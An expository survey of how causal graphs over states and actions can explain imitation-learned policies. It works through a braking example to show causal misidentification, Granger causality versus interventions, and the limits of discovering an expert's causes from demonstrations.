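# Causal graphs over states and actions as explanations of imitation-learned policies

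## What it means to explain an imitated policy with a causal graph

A policy is a rule that turns a situation into an action. A driver's policy, for example, determines when to brake. In imitation learning, engineers record an expert at work and train a program, usually a neural network, to do what the expert did. The trained program may act very much like the expert, but its policy is encoded in a large set of numerical weights, and nobody can tell by reading those weights which features of a situation drive its choices. A causal graph is one way to present the policy in readable form. Its nodes are the measured features of the situation and the available actions, and an arrow runs from one node to another wherever the first influences the second.

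### Learning a policy from demonstrations

*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines imitation learning as a setting in which an agent acquires a policy by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents, collectively called the expert. The expert may be a person or a slow, specialised algorithm that engineers want to replace with something faster. The agent learns from demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions. A state is a list of measured values, called state variables, such as speed or blood pressure. The trained policy is called the imitator.

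Behaviour cloning, the older and simpler procedure, treats imitation as ordinary supervised prediction. Each recorded moment is a training example, with the state as the input and the expert's action as the correct output. Training adjusts the network until its predicted actions match the recorded ones as closely as possible, and requires only the recordings. The best-known weakness of behaviour cloning is that errors compound. One small mistake puts the imitator in a situation the expert never got into, where it has no examples to draw on and is likely to make a bigger mistake. As de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) observed in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, the training also ignores how the expert and the environment act on each other, so a variable that merely accompanies the expert's action can be as useful for prediction as the variable that prompted it.

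*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) proposed a different procedure, GAIL, which trains two networks against each other. The policy acts in the environment or a simulator, and a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the policy's state-action pairs from the expert's. The policy receives a reward of −log(1 − D(s, a)), where D(s, a) is the discriminator's rating of how expert-like action a is in state s, so its reward rises as it becomes harder to tell apart from the expert. Training aims to match the expert's occupancy measure, the distribution of state-action pairs that a policy produces as it runs. Each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, so an imitator that matched the expert's perfectly would have the expert's policy. Unlike behaviour cloning, GAIL requires the imitator to act in the environment during training.

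Both procedures produce a network that outputs actions but no reasons for them. A third approach, inverse reinforcement learning, partly explains the actions by inferring the reward that the expert seems to be pursuing. But even if we know that a driver wants to arrive soon and avoid hitting anyone, we still don't know which of the things in view make the driver brake.

### One decision or the whole policy

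Somebody who asks for an explanation of a policy may want to know about one decision, such as why a car braked just now, or about the policy as a whole, such as what the car brakes for. Research on explaining such agents calls the first kind of explanation local and the second global. *TREX* (2026), a paper on explaining agents that pursue several objectives at once, describes local methods as accounting for specific decisions and global ones as describing an agent's overall patterns of behaviour.

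*STACHE* (2025), a paper on local explanation, classes saliency maps, which score each input by how much it mattered to one particular decision, as local. It classes methods that distil a policy into a decision tree as global. These methods train a readable tree of yes-or-no questions to reproduce the policy's choices. A causal graph over states and actions is also a global explanation, so its builder makes a broader claim than someone who offers a saliency map. If the graph has no arrow from the dashboard to the brake, the dashboard should make no difference to braking in any situation the graph covers, including situations nobody has looked at yet, and a single counterexample counts against the graph.

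A graph can also explain behavior in a single situation. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) builds both global and local explanations for agents trained by trial and error in a strategy game and other simulated environments. Its global causal graph shows how the chosen features depend on one another across many replayed episodes, while its local causal model covers one situation and assigns a strength to each arrow.

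### The braking example

One small case will do for most of what follows. A car moves through town in discrete time steps, and at each step t four things are either true or false:

- Pₜ: a pedestrian is ahead.
- Oₜ: the camera reports a pedestrian. It is sometimes wrong.
- Bₜ: the driver brakes. The driver has good eyes and brakes exactly when a pedestrian is ahead.
- Lₜ: the brake light on the dashboard is on. It shows whether the car braked one step earlier.

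The graph has four kinds of arrow. One runs from Pₜ to Bₜ, because the pedestrian makes the driver brake, and another from Pₜ to Oₜ, because the pedestrian makes the camera respond. A third runs from Bₜ₋₁ to Lₜ, because the previous braking affects the present light. The fourth runs from Pₜ₋₁ to Pₜ, because a pedestrian who is in the road now will probably still be there a moment later. No arrow runs from O or L to B, because the driver looks through the windscreen and doesn't use the camera or the dashboard.

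The demonstrations contain O, L and B but not P, so an imitator trained on them has to decide when to brake from the camera and the light. Suppose that a pedestrian is ahead at 10% of steps, that a pedestrian who is ahead at one step has a 90% chance of still being ahead at the next, and that the camera is wrong 10% of the time whether or not a pedestrian is there.

### Graphs, interventions and Granger causality

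In a causal graph, an arrow from X to Y (for example, *Pₜ → Bₜ*) means that changing X while holding the other variables fixed changes Y. A missing arrow is also informative. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) draws an imitator's graph with observation variables and actions as nodes. One of the observation variables has no causal effect on the policy, so the robot measures it but acts the same whatever its value.

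A directed acyclic graph, or DAG, is a directed graph in which no path of arrows leads back to its starting point. Giving each variable a separate node for each time step normally prevents such loops. Suppose braking turns on a light, and an imitator brakes whenever the light is on. Without time steps, the graph has a loop from brake to light and back to brake. With time steps, it becomes Bₜ₋₁ → Lₜ → Bₜ, which has no loop. *One Thing Leads to Another* (Butler, Machlanski et al., 2026), a tutorial on finding causal graphs in time series, calls the first kind a summary graph, which shows only which variable affects which and may contain cycles. It calls the second a window graph, which also shows the delays and cannot contain cycles.

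A structural causal model adds the mechanism behind each arrow. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) defines it by four ingredients: variables inside the model, background factors outside it, a function that computes each inside variable from its causes and the background factors, and a probability distribution over the background factors. For the driver, three of the functions are Bₜ = Pₜ, Lₜ = Bₜ₋₁, and Oₜ = Pₜ unless the camera errs. The fourth function makes Pₜ depend on Pₜ₋₁ and on chance. The background factors are the camera's errors and the arrivals and departures of pedestrians.

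An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable X to a chosen value x from outside. In the graph, it removes every arrow that points into X, because X's usual causes no longer determine it. Setting a variable to a value can lead to a different result from observing it at that value. In the recorded data, the driver brakes at nine in ten of the steps where the light is on, because the light means that a pedestrian was ahead one step earlier. If a mechanic rewires the dashboard so that the light is always on, which is do(L = on), the driver brakes at one step in ten, as often as before the rewiring.

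The gap can even reverse a conclusion. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a clinic whose physicians give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment 1 to the rest. Age runs on a scale from 0 to 1. A patient on treatment 0 recovers if his age is below 0.4, and a patient on treatment 1 recovers if it is below 0.4 − Δ, where Δ is between 0 and 0.4. If Δ = 0.2, the clinic's records show that nobody on treatment 0 recovers, while a quarter of those on treatment 1 do. Yet treatment 0 would cure 40% of patients if everybody received it, and treatment 1 only 20%. The physicians had reserved the better treatment for people too old to recover on either. The example is troubling for imitation learning because an imitator of these physicians would train on the records of their decisions.

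Interventions are often impossible, and researchers then fall back on prediction. X Granger-causes Y, in the sense that Clive Granger introduced in the 1960s, if Y is better predicted with X than without it, given the other variables available. Butler and colleagues write the condition as an inequality between variances:

Var(Yₜ₊₁ | past of X, Y and Z) < Var(Yₜ₊₁ | past of Y and Z),

where Z stands for any other signals in the system. The classic test fits two linear models of Y, one with the past values of X and one without, and checks statistically whether the extra terms earn their place. Methods for explaining imitators use the same idea with the current state as the input and the action as the thing to predict.

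In the braking example, when the camera reports a pedestrian, the chance that the driver brakes is 50%, since false alarms are as common as true ones at the rates assumed above. The chance rises to about 99% if the light is also on and falls to about 9% if it is off. So for an imitator whose only inputs are the current O and L, the light Granger-causes braking, although the driver never looks at it. An imitator that brakes because the light is on commits what de Haan and colleagues call causal misidentification. Whether the light Granger-causes braking depends on which other inputs are included. If they included P or the previous braking action, the light would not improve the prediction.

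Butler and colleagues warn that an arrow in a published graph can have several meanings. It may mean that X helps to predict Y, that X and Y change together, or that intervening to set X would change the distribution of Y. These three meanings often produce the same graph, but not always, because different mechanisms can generate identical data. Readers of a causal graph should therefore find out which meaning its arrows have before drawing conclusions from it.

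### Where the idea came from

The braking example is adapted from the 2019 paper by de Haan and colleagues, which treated imitation as a causal problem. In their version, the network sees a camera image of both the road and the dashboard. They wanted a policy that still works once the imitator is driving, rather than an explanation. But their method does contain a graph, in the form of a list with one yes-or-no entry per state variable, recording whether that variable has an arrow to the expert's action. With n variables there are 2ⁿ such lists, and the method selects among them by querying the expert further or by trying policies out in the environment. The selected list shows which variables the policy uses, so the method produces something like an explanation as a by-product.

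*Dynamic Causal Discovery in Imitation Learning*, a workshop paper at the 2021 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, made explanation a goal in its own right. It proposed a self-explaining imitator that, at each time step, extracts a causal graph from the history and current state and uses it to predict the action. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024) published the full version, *Interpretable Imitation Learning with Dynamic Causal Relations*, at WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining, and called the method CAIL, for causal-augmented imitation learning. CAIL learns a few graphs and switches between them, because a physician's reasons for choosing a drug may change as a disease gets worse. In a test on intensive-care records, the graphs contained strong arrows from severe liver disease to the antibiotics meropenem and tobramycin. These arrows describe what leads the imitator to recommend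 the drugs, not whether the drugs work.

Zhao and colleagues motivate their method by criticising existing tools. They find saliency maps computed from gradients or from attention (the weights by which some networks concentrate on parts of their input) noisy and hard to interpret, and they object that explanations of single instances don't show the policy as a whole. They also think other methods assume too much about how the agent works. The objection about single instances follows from what a saliency map is. The claim that saliency maps are noisy and hard to interpret is empirical, and their experiments do not test it, because they compare CAIL with other ways of discovering causal graphs and with other imitators, but not with saliency maps. When the method appeared, they had therefore not yet shown that the graph is the more readable explanation.

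Related work studies agents that learn by trial and error from rewards instead of from an expert. According to Zhang and colleagues, Madumal and others in 2020 attached an agent's actions to the arrows of a causal graph, but needed domain experts to draw the graph first. In 2023, Yu and others inferred the arrows from data using conditional independence tests, which check whether two variables are still related once others are held fixed. CausalXRL replaces those tests, which become very slow as the number of variables grows, with a fitted model for each pair of variables. These methods partly carry over to imitators, since a finished policy can be probed in much the same way however it was trained.

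To build such a graph for either kind of agent, the builder first chooses the variables and decides what the arrows will describe. The expert's graph and the imitator's cannot be the same, because the driver in the example responds to P, which the imitator never receives. The builder next checks what can be learned from the demonstrations, since computation cannot recover a distinction that is missing from the recordings. There are then three ways to obtain the graph: learn it together with the policy, intervene to find the expert's causes, or probe a finished policy from outside. The builder then tests the graph against a known answer where one exists, and against the imitator's behaviour otherwise. Interpretation comes last, because an arrow is worth interpreting only after the builder has established what it means and whether it is there.

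## Choosing the variables and deciding what the arrows describe

A graph over states and actions can describe the expert, the imitator or the environment, and an arrow that is correct for one may be wrong for another. Suppose that, in the braking example, training has produced an imitator that ignores the camera and brakes exactly when the brake light Lₜ is on. At the rates assumed earlier, this rule agrees with the driver at 98% of the recorded steps, and no other rule based on the current camera report and light does better. Copying the camera report agrees at only 90%.

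### Three systems that a graph can describe

The driver's graph contains Pₜ → Bₜ, while the imitator's contains Lₜ → Bₜ. The environment's graph contains Bₜ₋₁ → Lₜ, which depends on the car's wiring and is the same whoever is driving.

Testing each arrow requires a different experiment. To test the driver's arrow, an experimenter would put a dummy in the road and watch whether the driver brakes. To test the imitator's, she would change only the value of the light in the imitator's input and see whether its braking changes. To test the environment's, she would press the pedal and check the dashboard light a moment later. Someone who mistakes the imitator's arrow for the driver's will wrongly expect the driver to stop braking when the bulb burns out.

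Predicting how the imitator will behave on the road requires both the imitator's graph and the environment's. The environment sets Lₜ = Bₜ₋₁ and the imitator sets Bₜ = Lₜ, so Bₜ = Bₜ₋₁. The car will therefore keep braking if it starts out braking and otherwise never brake, whatever is in front of it. The imitator's graph shows what the imitator relies on, but it doesn't reveal this failure without the environment's arrow from Bₜ₋₁ to Lₜ.

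### Four kinds of arrow

A state-to-action arrow describes a policy, and the source of the action data determines whose policy it is. A graph fitted to the recorded actions describes the driver's policy, while one fitted to the imitator's outputs for the same states describes the imitator's. Both graphs will probably have a node labelled B, so it helps to give the two actions different names.

Arrows from actions to states (such as Bₜ₋₁ → Lₜ) and between states (such as Pₜ₋₁ → Pₜ and Pₜ → Oₜ) describe the environment, which determines what happens next. A policy has neither kind of arrow because it only turns a state into an action.

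Arrows from one action to another are harder to classify. If a driver tends to keep braking because he has begun, Bₜ₋₁ → Bₜ describes his policy. An imitator can have such an arrow only if it receives its previous action as an input or remembers it. But the same arrow appears when the graph's builder leaves out a variable between the two actions. For example, when the imitator that copies the light is driving, leaving the light out of its graph shortens Bₜ₋₁ → Lₜ → Bₜ to Bₜ₋₁ → Bₜ. The result looks like a habit, although this imitator has no memory and the arrow from Bₜ₋₁ to Lₜ describes the car's wiring. Actions chosen at the same moment can also influence one another, as when choosing one antibiotic leads a physician to leave out another.

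A CAIL graph can contain all these kinds of arrow because its nodes include every state variable and every action. Zhao and colleagues write that they intervene on the variables the agent uses for prediction and "are not discovering causal relations of real-world data". The state-to-action arrows therefore describe the imitator, but the state-to-state arrows have no obvious meaning. Zhao and colleagues give the example of an arrow from blood pressure to heart rate. The policy does not choose a patient's heart rate, so that arrow cannot be one of the policy's reasons.

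The state-to-state arrows come from an extra task that Zhao and colleagues added to guide the search, in which a second predictor forecasts the next value of every state variable. On a modest interpretation, an arrow from blood pressure to heart rate means that this predictor forecasts heart rate better when it is given blood pressure, which is Granger causality within the recorded patients. The arrow may also affect the policy indirectly, because the network passes information along the arrows in two rounds before it chooses an action. Blood pressure can therefore influence the choice of a drug through heart rate without having its own arrow to the drug.

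Neither interpretation is a claim about physiology, though a doctor would naturally read the graph as one. Zhao and colleagues add to the confusion by scoring CAIL's graphs against the true connections in a simulated system of oscillators, where an arrow counts as right only if it matches the simulated world. A builder using CAIL would do well to draw the state-to-state arrows in a different style. A missing arrow can also mislead, because CAIL gives each action's predictor that action's previous value directly, so the imitator can depend on its last action without an arrow to show it.

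### Inputs or things in the world

People who agree that a graph is about the imitator may still disagree about whether its actions are caused by the numbers it receives or by the things outside the computer that those numbers represent. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) distinguish the true features of an object from the inputs given to the algorithm. They treat the inputs as the causes of the output, however the true features are related. They were criticizing the theory behind SHAP, a popular tool for dividing the credit for a model's output among its inputs. Calculating one input's contribution requires an assumption about the inputs left out, and SHAP's theory allows the known inputs to be used as evidence about the missing ones.

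Their simplest example is a model that returns its first input and ignores its second, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. Both inputs are 0 or 1, they are always equal in the data, and each value occurs half the time, so the average output is ½. Take the case x₁ = x₂ = 1, where the output is ½ above average. If x₂ = 1 counts as evidence that x₁ = 1, then learning x₂ alone raises the expected output from ½ to 1, and the ignored input ends up with ¼, half of the credit. If the analyst instead sets x₂ to 1 and lets x₁ vary as usual, the expected output stays at ½ and x₂ gets nothing. Janzing and colleagues argue for the second calculation:

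E[Y | do(X₂ = x₂)] = E[f(X₁, x₂)],

where X₁ keeps its usual distribution.

The light-copying imitator gives a similar result. On the recorded states it brakes at 10% of all steps, but at 46% of the steps where the camera reports a pedestrian, because the camera's report and the light tend to be on together. Forcing the camera's report on leaves the braking rate at 10%. *Neural Network Attributions* (2019) likewise treats the network itself as a structural causal model, and separates that task from finding which features cause which in the data. However, setting inputs freely creates states that never occur on the road, and the network's response to them may not matter.

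Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, argue that raw inputs are often at the wrong level for an explanation, since a single pixel may contribute very little to an image classifier's output. Instead of pixels, their graph contains the classifier's output and features that people can name, such as the shape of a bird's wing. They learn the edges with FCI, an existing algorithm that allows for hidden confounders, and specify in advance that the output cannot cause the features. An arrow from a feature to the output marks a cause, a double-headed arrow marks a hidden common cause, and an edge with a circle at one end marks a relationship that the data leave undetermined.

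They tried this on 5,000 simulated images of bars, circles and rectangles. The outcome depended only on vertical bars and circles, but circles also made rectangles more likely. After training a network to predict the outcome from the pixels, they left circles off the list of features, as an annotator might by mistake. FCI marked vertical bars as a possible cause of the network's output and joined rectangles to the output with a double-headed arrow. Both results were correct, and the second indicated that the list lacked an important feature.

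The braking example can also have a double-headed arrow. Suppose a builder runs the light-copying imitator on the recorded states and graphs only the pedestrian and the imitator's braking. The two are correlated only because a pedestrian who was there one step earlier is probably still there, and also made the driver brake, which turned on the light that the imitator copies. The correct edge is Pₜ ↔ Bₜ, where B is now the imitator's action.

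The two positions are compatible because they concern different nodes. If the nodes are the imitator's complete inputs, no hidden confounder can affect both the inputs and the output, as Sani and colleagues accept for pixels. The builder can then find the arrows by changing the inputs. If the nodes are things in the scene, hidden confounders are possible, and the builder needs either a method that allows for them or a way to change the scene. Both kinds of node can be causes at once. An imitator that copied the camera would have the chain Pₜ → Oₜ → Bₜ, in which the pedestrian causes the input and the input causes the braking.

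The choice also depends on what the explanation is for. Chen, Janizek and colleagues argued in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that credit scoring and biological discovery call for different calculations, because the goal in credit scoring is to explain the model, while in biological discovery the model is a means of learning about biology. *FADO* (2026) similarly distinguishes the features a model uses from the features someone should change in the world to get a different outcome.

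Karimi (2026), in *Position*, sorts questions in much the same way. The question of why most successful applicants are male concerns the causal model of the world, while a question about a network's internal workings concerns the causal model of the network. He also proves that the true causal model is enough to answer every such question. But he defines a correct answer as one that matches the true model, so the proof is little help to someone who hasn't yet found that model.

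### Choosing the nodes

Raw measurements make the simplest nodes when they are few and already have names, like blood pressure or speed. The builder can set them directly in the imitator's input and see what changes. Many tasks have too many measurements for this. Zhang and colleagues study a strategy game whose raw state has 6,912 numbers, and they replace these with counts of each type of unit, chosen by experts.

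Features that experts name are readable, but the experts may leave out something the policy uses, as the missing circles show, or name too many features. Sani and colleagues consolidated the 312 yes-or-no labels on each of their bird photographs into 26 attributes, partly because many combinations of labels would otherwise have occurred rarely or never. They also warn against features that determine one another, which most graph-learning algorithms cannot handle. In the braking example, "the light is on" and "the car braked one step ago" always have the same value in the recordings, so if a graph contains both, no amount of recorded data can determine which should have the arrow.

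A builder can instead let an autoencoder choose the variables. This network compresses an observation into a short list of numbers, called latent variables, and then reconstructs the observation from them. De Haan and colleagues used a type of autoencoder called a β-VAE to turn Atari game screens into 30 or 50 numbers, picking the smallest size whose reconstructions still looked good. This requires no labeling, but the variables have no names, so the builder has to work out what each one means by changing it and looking at the resulting picture. Sani and colleagues tried several automatic methods on their own problem and found none suitable. In their view, the more a method learns its features from data, the less likely people are to understand them.

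### Disentanglement

Latent variables are disentangled when each one captures a single factor of variation, such as the position of the ball or the position of the paddle. Causal graphs require disentangled variables because they include or exclude whole variables. Suppose an expert's action depends on velocity v and not on the previous action a, but the builder's variables are the mixtures u = (v + a)/√2 and w = (v − a)/√2. Since v = (u + w)/√2, the expert's action depends on both u and w, and the correct graph has an arrow from each. An imitator that receives both can recover a as easily as v, and the builder cannot get rid of the nuisance variable a by removing either arrow.

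De Haan and colleagues tested this in MountainCar, a simulated task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The state had three numbers, one of which was the previous action, included as a nuisance variable. They mixed the three numbers with a fixed random rotation and ran their search for the right graph on both the original and rotated states. With 30 episodes of trying out policies in the environment, the average reward was −137 for the original state and −145 for the rotated one. With 20 queries to the expert, it was −140 and −165. In the standard version of the task, the car loses a point for each time step, so it took about 8 more steps with the rotated state in the first case and 25 more in the second. Both differences are in the direction the theory predicts, but they come from one small task and are reported without error margins, so the gap of 8 may be due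 to chance.

### Merging and splitting variables

Named and well-separated variables can still be too coarse or too fine, and merging or splitting them can change the arrows. In the light-copying imitator's graph, braking (B) has an arrow from the light (L) and none from the camera's report (O). Suppose a builder merges L and O into one variable, A, which is on when either of them is on. The imitator never brakes when A is off and brakes at about half of the recorded steps when A is on, so the merged graph has the arrow A → B. A reader would wrongly conclude that the camera's report helps to make the imitator brake.

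The merged variable also makes the intervention do(A = on) ambiguous. The imitator brakes if the experimenter turns A on through the light, but nothing happens if she does it through the camera's report. When two ways of setting a variable to the same value have different effects, the builder should split the variable.

### Learned concepts inside a policy

Another option is to train a network to compute named variables inside the policy. Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) do this with CCW-Net in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*. They freeze a finished policy's weights and use a dataset labelled with the concepts that apply at each moment. In one task, an aircraft follows another through manoeuvres, and exactly two of the four concepts (lead pursuit, lag pursuit, climb and dive) apply at a time.

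A new network, the concept encoder, turns the frozen policy's last internal layer into one vector for each concept. The vector's length, between 0 and 1, encodes whether the concept is present, and its direction encodes how the concept is expressed in that situation. A second new network, h, computes the action from these vectors alone, so an experimenter can intervene on a concept by replacing its vector or setting it to zero. The explanation applies to this combined policy, not to the final layers of the original one.

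CCW-Net also uses interventions in training. The contribution of concept j is

Δⱼ = h(only concept j on) − h(all concepts off),

and training pushes the contributions of the concepts that apply, added to h(all concepts off), towards the expert's action. It also pushes the contributions of all the concepts to add up to the total change in output. A further penalty applies when a concept is absent and switching it on artificially changes the action. This is a strange thing to penalise. If "climb" is one of the causes of the aircraft's pitch command, switching it on ought to change the command, so the penalty seems to pull against the arrow that the explanation is supposed to contain.

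Rountree and colleagues test the result with a separate procedure. They take similar moments whose labels differ in one respect, such as lead pursuit with climb and lead pursuit with dive, swap the concept vectors between them step by step, and measure how much the action changes. Swapping the vectors for absent concepts should change it very little. In the aircraft task, the concepts that applied accounted for 94.5% of the measured effect, or 88.1% without the extra penalties, so most of the result comes from the design of the network.

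CW-Net, an earlier system, recognised its concepts correctly more than 90% of the time, but the concepts that applied to the situation accounted for only 50.0% of the effect on the action, the share expected if their labels had no bearing on it. A concept can therefore describe the situation accurately without justifying an arrow to the action. Disentanglement is not enough to justify an arrow either. The iVAE method had a perfect score on a standard measure of disentanglement in the same task, but its applicable concepts accounted for only 47.6% of the effect.

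These figures concern the effects of concepts on the model's output, and Rountree and colleagues make no claim about effects in the world that produced the data. They assume that the list of concepts captures the main factors behind the policy's actions, and they tested what happens when it doesn't by shortening the list. In these further aircraft runs, the full list gave 97.3%. Removing one concept lowered the figure to between 79.9% and 94.6%, depending on the concept, while merging two left it at 95.6% or more. In a car-racing game with three concepts (left, right and straight), the full list gave 75.3%, and merging two concepts gave between 56.9% and 95.7%. Errors in the labels lowered accuracy more than most of these changes. With 10% label noise, the aircraft figure fell to 71.6%, although the system still recognised its concepts almost as accurately as before.

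## What demonstrations can and cannot reveal about causes

After choosing the nodes, the builder has to find out which state variables have an arrow to the expert's action. The demonstrations show which variables tend to accompany which actions, but a variable may accompany an action without influencing it. Sometimes it is an effect of the expert's earlier action, and sometimes it shares an unrecorded cause with the current action. More recordings of the same kind may not help, because they contain the same correlations.

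### How an effect of acting comes to look like a reason

De Haan and colleagues trace causal misidentification to the previous time step. The previous state and action influence the variables in the current state, including those the expert ignores. They also influence the expert's next action, through the variables that the expert does respond to. In the braking example, this connects the light to the driver's braking by the path

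Lₜ ← Bₜ₋₁ ← Pₜ₋₁ → Pₜ → Bₜ.

A pedestrian in the road made the driver brake at the previous step, which turned on the brake light. The pedestrian is probably still there, so the driver brakes again.

*GABRIL* (2025), a paper on guiding imitators with records of where the expert looked, points out that behaviour cloning does not force the policy to rely only on causes. Engineers normally test an imitator on demonstrations kept out of training, but this does not reveal the problem, because the expert produced those demonstrations too and the brake light is just as informative in them. The correlation breaks when the imitator starts to drive, because the light then shows what the imitator did one step earlier. If it misses a pedestrian who has just appeared, the light stays off, and nothing prompts the imitator to brake at the next step either.

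### Evidence from benchmarks, driving and a bookshelf

De Haan and colleagues tested this explanation by adding the previous action to the state in five standard tasks. In MountainCar and Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot), they appended it to the list of numbers that makes up the state. In the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown, they showed it as a small digit on the screen. They gave other imitators, with the same network design and demonstrations, random noise in place of the previous action, or a screen without the digit.

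All the imitators predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. When they acted for themselves, the imitators that couldn't see the previous action approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew. Those that could see it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or failed completely. In Pong, the imitator that saw the digit showing the previous action predicted held-out demonstrations better but still played worse.

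GAIL is a useful comparison because it trains in situations its own actions produced. Its training curves with and without the previous action did not differ significantly, as one would expect if the harm comes from replacing the expert's actions with the imitator's.

The researchers had added the nuisance variable to all these tasks. For a more natural case, they reproduce results from *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*, in which Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019) trained imitators to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Two imitators saw the road from above, and one of them also received the car's own recent positions.

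| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Validation perplexity (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The imitator with the history predicted the expert better than the imitator without it, but drove about half as far. De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence that causal misidentification is common in realistic settings. Ordinary overfitting is an unlikely explanation, since it would have worsened predictions on held-out demonstrations. But the collision counts vary widely, and the comparison doesn't identify the nuisance variable because it doesn't isolate what the imitator took from the history.

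The way people collect demonstrations can also introduce a nuisance variable. In an experiment in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a real robot learned to pull a book off a shelf horizontally, or vertically if another book was stacked on top. In the demonstrations, a white background went with the horizontal pull. The robot often pulled horizontally in front of a white background even when there was a book on top, which then fell. It succeeded in only 44% of trials. Rebalancing the demonstrations raised the success rate to 84%. A different method, which trained classifiers to distinguish failed from successful states, wrongly attributed the failures to the stacked book, which was present when the robot failed, instead of the background that caused the wrong pull.

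### The braking example in numbers

To see how much a nuisance variable can contribute to prediction, suppose the car now drives on a busier street with a worse camera. A pedestrian is ahead half the time. Whether or not one is there, there is a 90% chance that this will still be the case at the next step. The camera is wrong 20% of the time.

The uncertainty that remains about the driver's action can be expressed in bits. If the chance of braking is p, the uncertainty is

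h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 bit for a coin toss and 0 for a certainty. An imitator that sees only the camera's report O is left with h(0.2) = 0.72 bits. One that sees only the light L is left with h(0.1) = 0.47 bits, because the light is wrong only when a pedestrian has just arrived or left.

An imitator with both inputs has about 0.36 bits of uncertainty left on average. The inputs agree at 74% of steps. When they agree, they are right 97% of the time, which leaves 0.18 bits. At the other 26% of steps, the light is right 69% of the time, which leaves 0.89 bits.

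The table also shows how often an imitator that always picks the more likely action would agree with the driver, first on the recordings and then when it drives the car itself.

| Inputs | Uncertainty about B | Agreement on recordings | Agreement when driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | 0.72 bits | 80% | 80% |
| L | 0.47 bits | 90% | 50% |
| O and L | 0.36 bits | 90% | 50% |
| P | 0 bits | 100% | 100% |
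| P and L | 0 bits | 100% | 100% |

As in the original example, the light Granger-causes braking when P is missing, and here it halves the uncertainty left by the camera's report. With O and L as inputs, the likelier action is always the one the light indicates, so the imitator ignores the camera. Like the light-copying imitator described earlier, it repeats its first action forever, which is right half the time over a long drive. An engineer who had only O and L and compared imitators on held-out demonstrations would reject the imitator that uses the camera alone, even though it drives best.

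Much of this comes from measurement error. The camera measures P imperfectly, and the light makes up for some of its errors. The light would reduce the uncertainty by 0.02 bits if the camera were wrong 1% of the time, by 0.12 bits at an error rate of 5%, by 0.21 at 10% and by 0.36 at 20%. A builder with enough data would therefore find that the light Granger-causes braking even if the camera were very good.

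That finding would not show that the imitator drives badly. If the camera is wrong less than 10% of the time, then it is more reliable than the light, so an imitator that picks the more likely action follows the camera whenever the two disagree. Granger causality shows that a variable contains extra information about the action, but not how much an imitator depends on that variable. CAIL learns its arrows from predictive value and applies the idea to the imitator's own predictions, where an arrow from the light may be correct.

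### When the past determines the present

Since the problem starts at the previous step, an obvious remedy is to hold that step fixed. Causal discovery algorithms can do this with conditional-independence tests. The PC algorithm, one of the most widely used, runs a series of them and finds the graphs that match the results. For imitation, the important test is whether a state variable still helps predict the action once the previous state and action are known. If it doesn't, the algorithm removes the arrow from that variable to the action.

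On the busier street, this works if the recordings include P. The previous braking fully determines the light, so the light adds no information about braking and loses its arrow. A pedestrian may have arrived or left since the previous step, so Pₜ still adds 0.47 bits and keeps its arrow.

The PC algorithm relies on faithfulness, the assumption that every independence in the data is reflected in the graph. De Haan and colleagues show that this assumption fails in MountainCar, where the car's previous position, velocity and action exactly determine its current position and velocity. Once those previous values are known, the current position and velocity add no information about the expert's current action, even though the expert is responding to them. The next table gives each variable's mutual information with the expert's action, the number of bits by which knowing the variable reduces uncertainty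 about the action.

| State variable | Mutual information | Mutual information given the past |
|---|---|---|
| First cause | 0.377 bits | 0.013 bits |
| Second cause | 0.707 bits | 0.019 bits |
| Previous action (nuisance) | 0.654 bits | 0.027 bits |

Neither column separates the two causes from the nuisance variable, the previous action. In the first column, the previous action ranks between the causes. In the second, all three values are close to zero and the previous action has the highest, so any threshold low enough to keep a real cause would also keep the previous action. The previous action is already part of the past and cannot add information to it, so its 0.027 bits must be estimation error, which is larger than the scores of both real causes.

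The same thing happens whenever a real cause can be predicted from the past. If a robot's instructions include a goal that stays the same throughout a demonstration, the goal may influence every action. But the previous state already contains the goal, so the test will remove the goal's arrow however many demonstrations the builder collects.

The builder could hold the other current variables fixed instead of the past. If the recordings contain everything the expert responds to, the previous action should not help predict the expert's next action once position and velocity are known, while position and velocity should still help. But this test requires the variables to vary separately. An expert who always drives up the hill in much the same way will nearly always have the same previous action at a given position and velocity, so the data will contain few cases that show which of them matters.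 This may be why some imitators in the benchmarks recovered when given many more demonstrations.

De Haan and colleagues also tried a method that assigns each possible graph a probability based on how well it fits the demonstrations, favoring graphs with few causes. They used these probabilities as a starting point for experiments with the expert or the environment. This starting point helped early on in MountainCar and made little or no difference in Hopper. Most of the improvement came from the experiments, which avoid the problem because the past no longer determines the variables' values. They also prove that, under faithfulness, a model that correctly predicts the expert's response to every possible setting of the state must have the right arrows into the action.

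### Hidden confounders

In the original braking example, the recordings do not include P. Holding the past fixed still removes the light's arrow, because the recordings include the previous braking. But even then, the camera's report provides about 0.1 bits of information about the driver's action, since it helps show whether a pedestrian has arrived or left. The test therefore draws an incorrect arrow from the camera to the driver's braking. The pedestrian is a hidden confounder, an unrecorded factor that influences both the camera's report and the driver's action.

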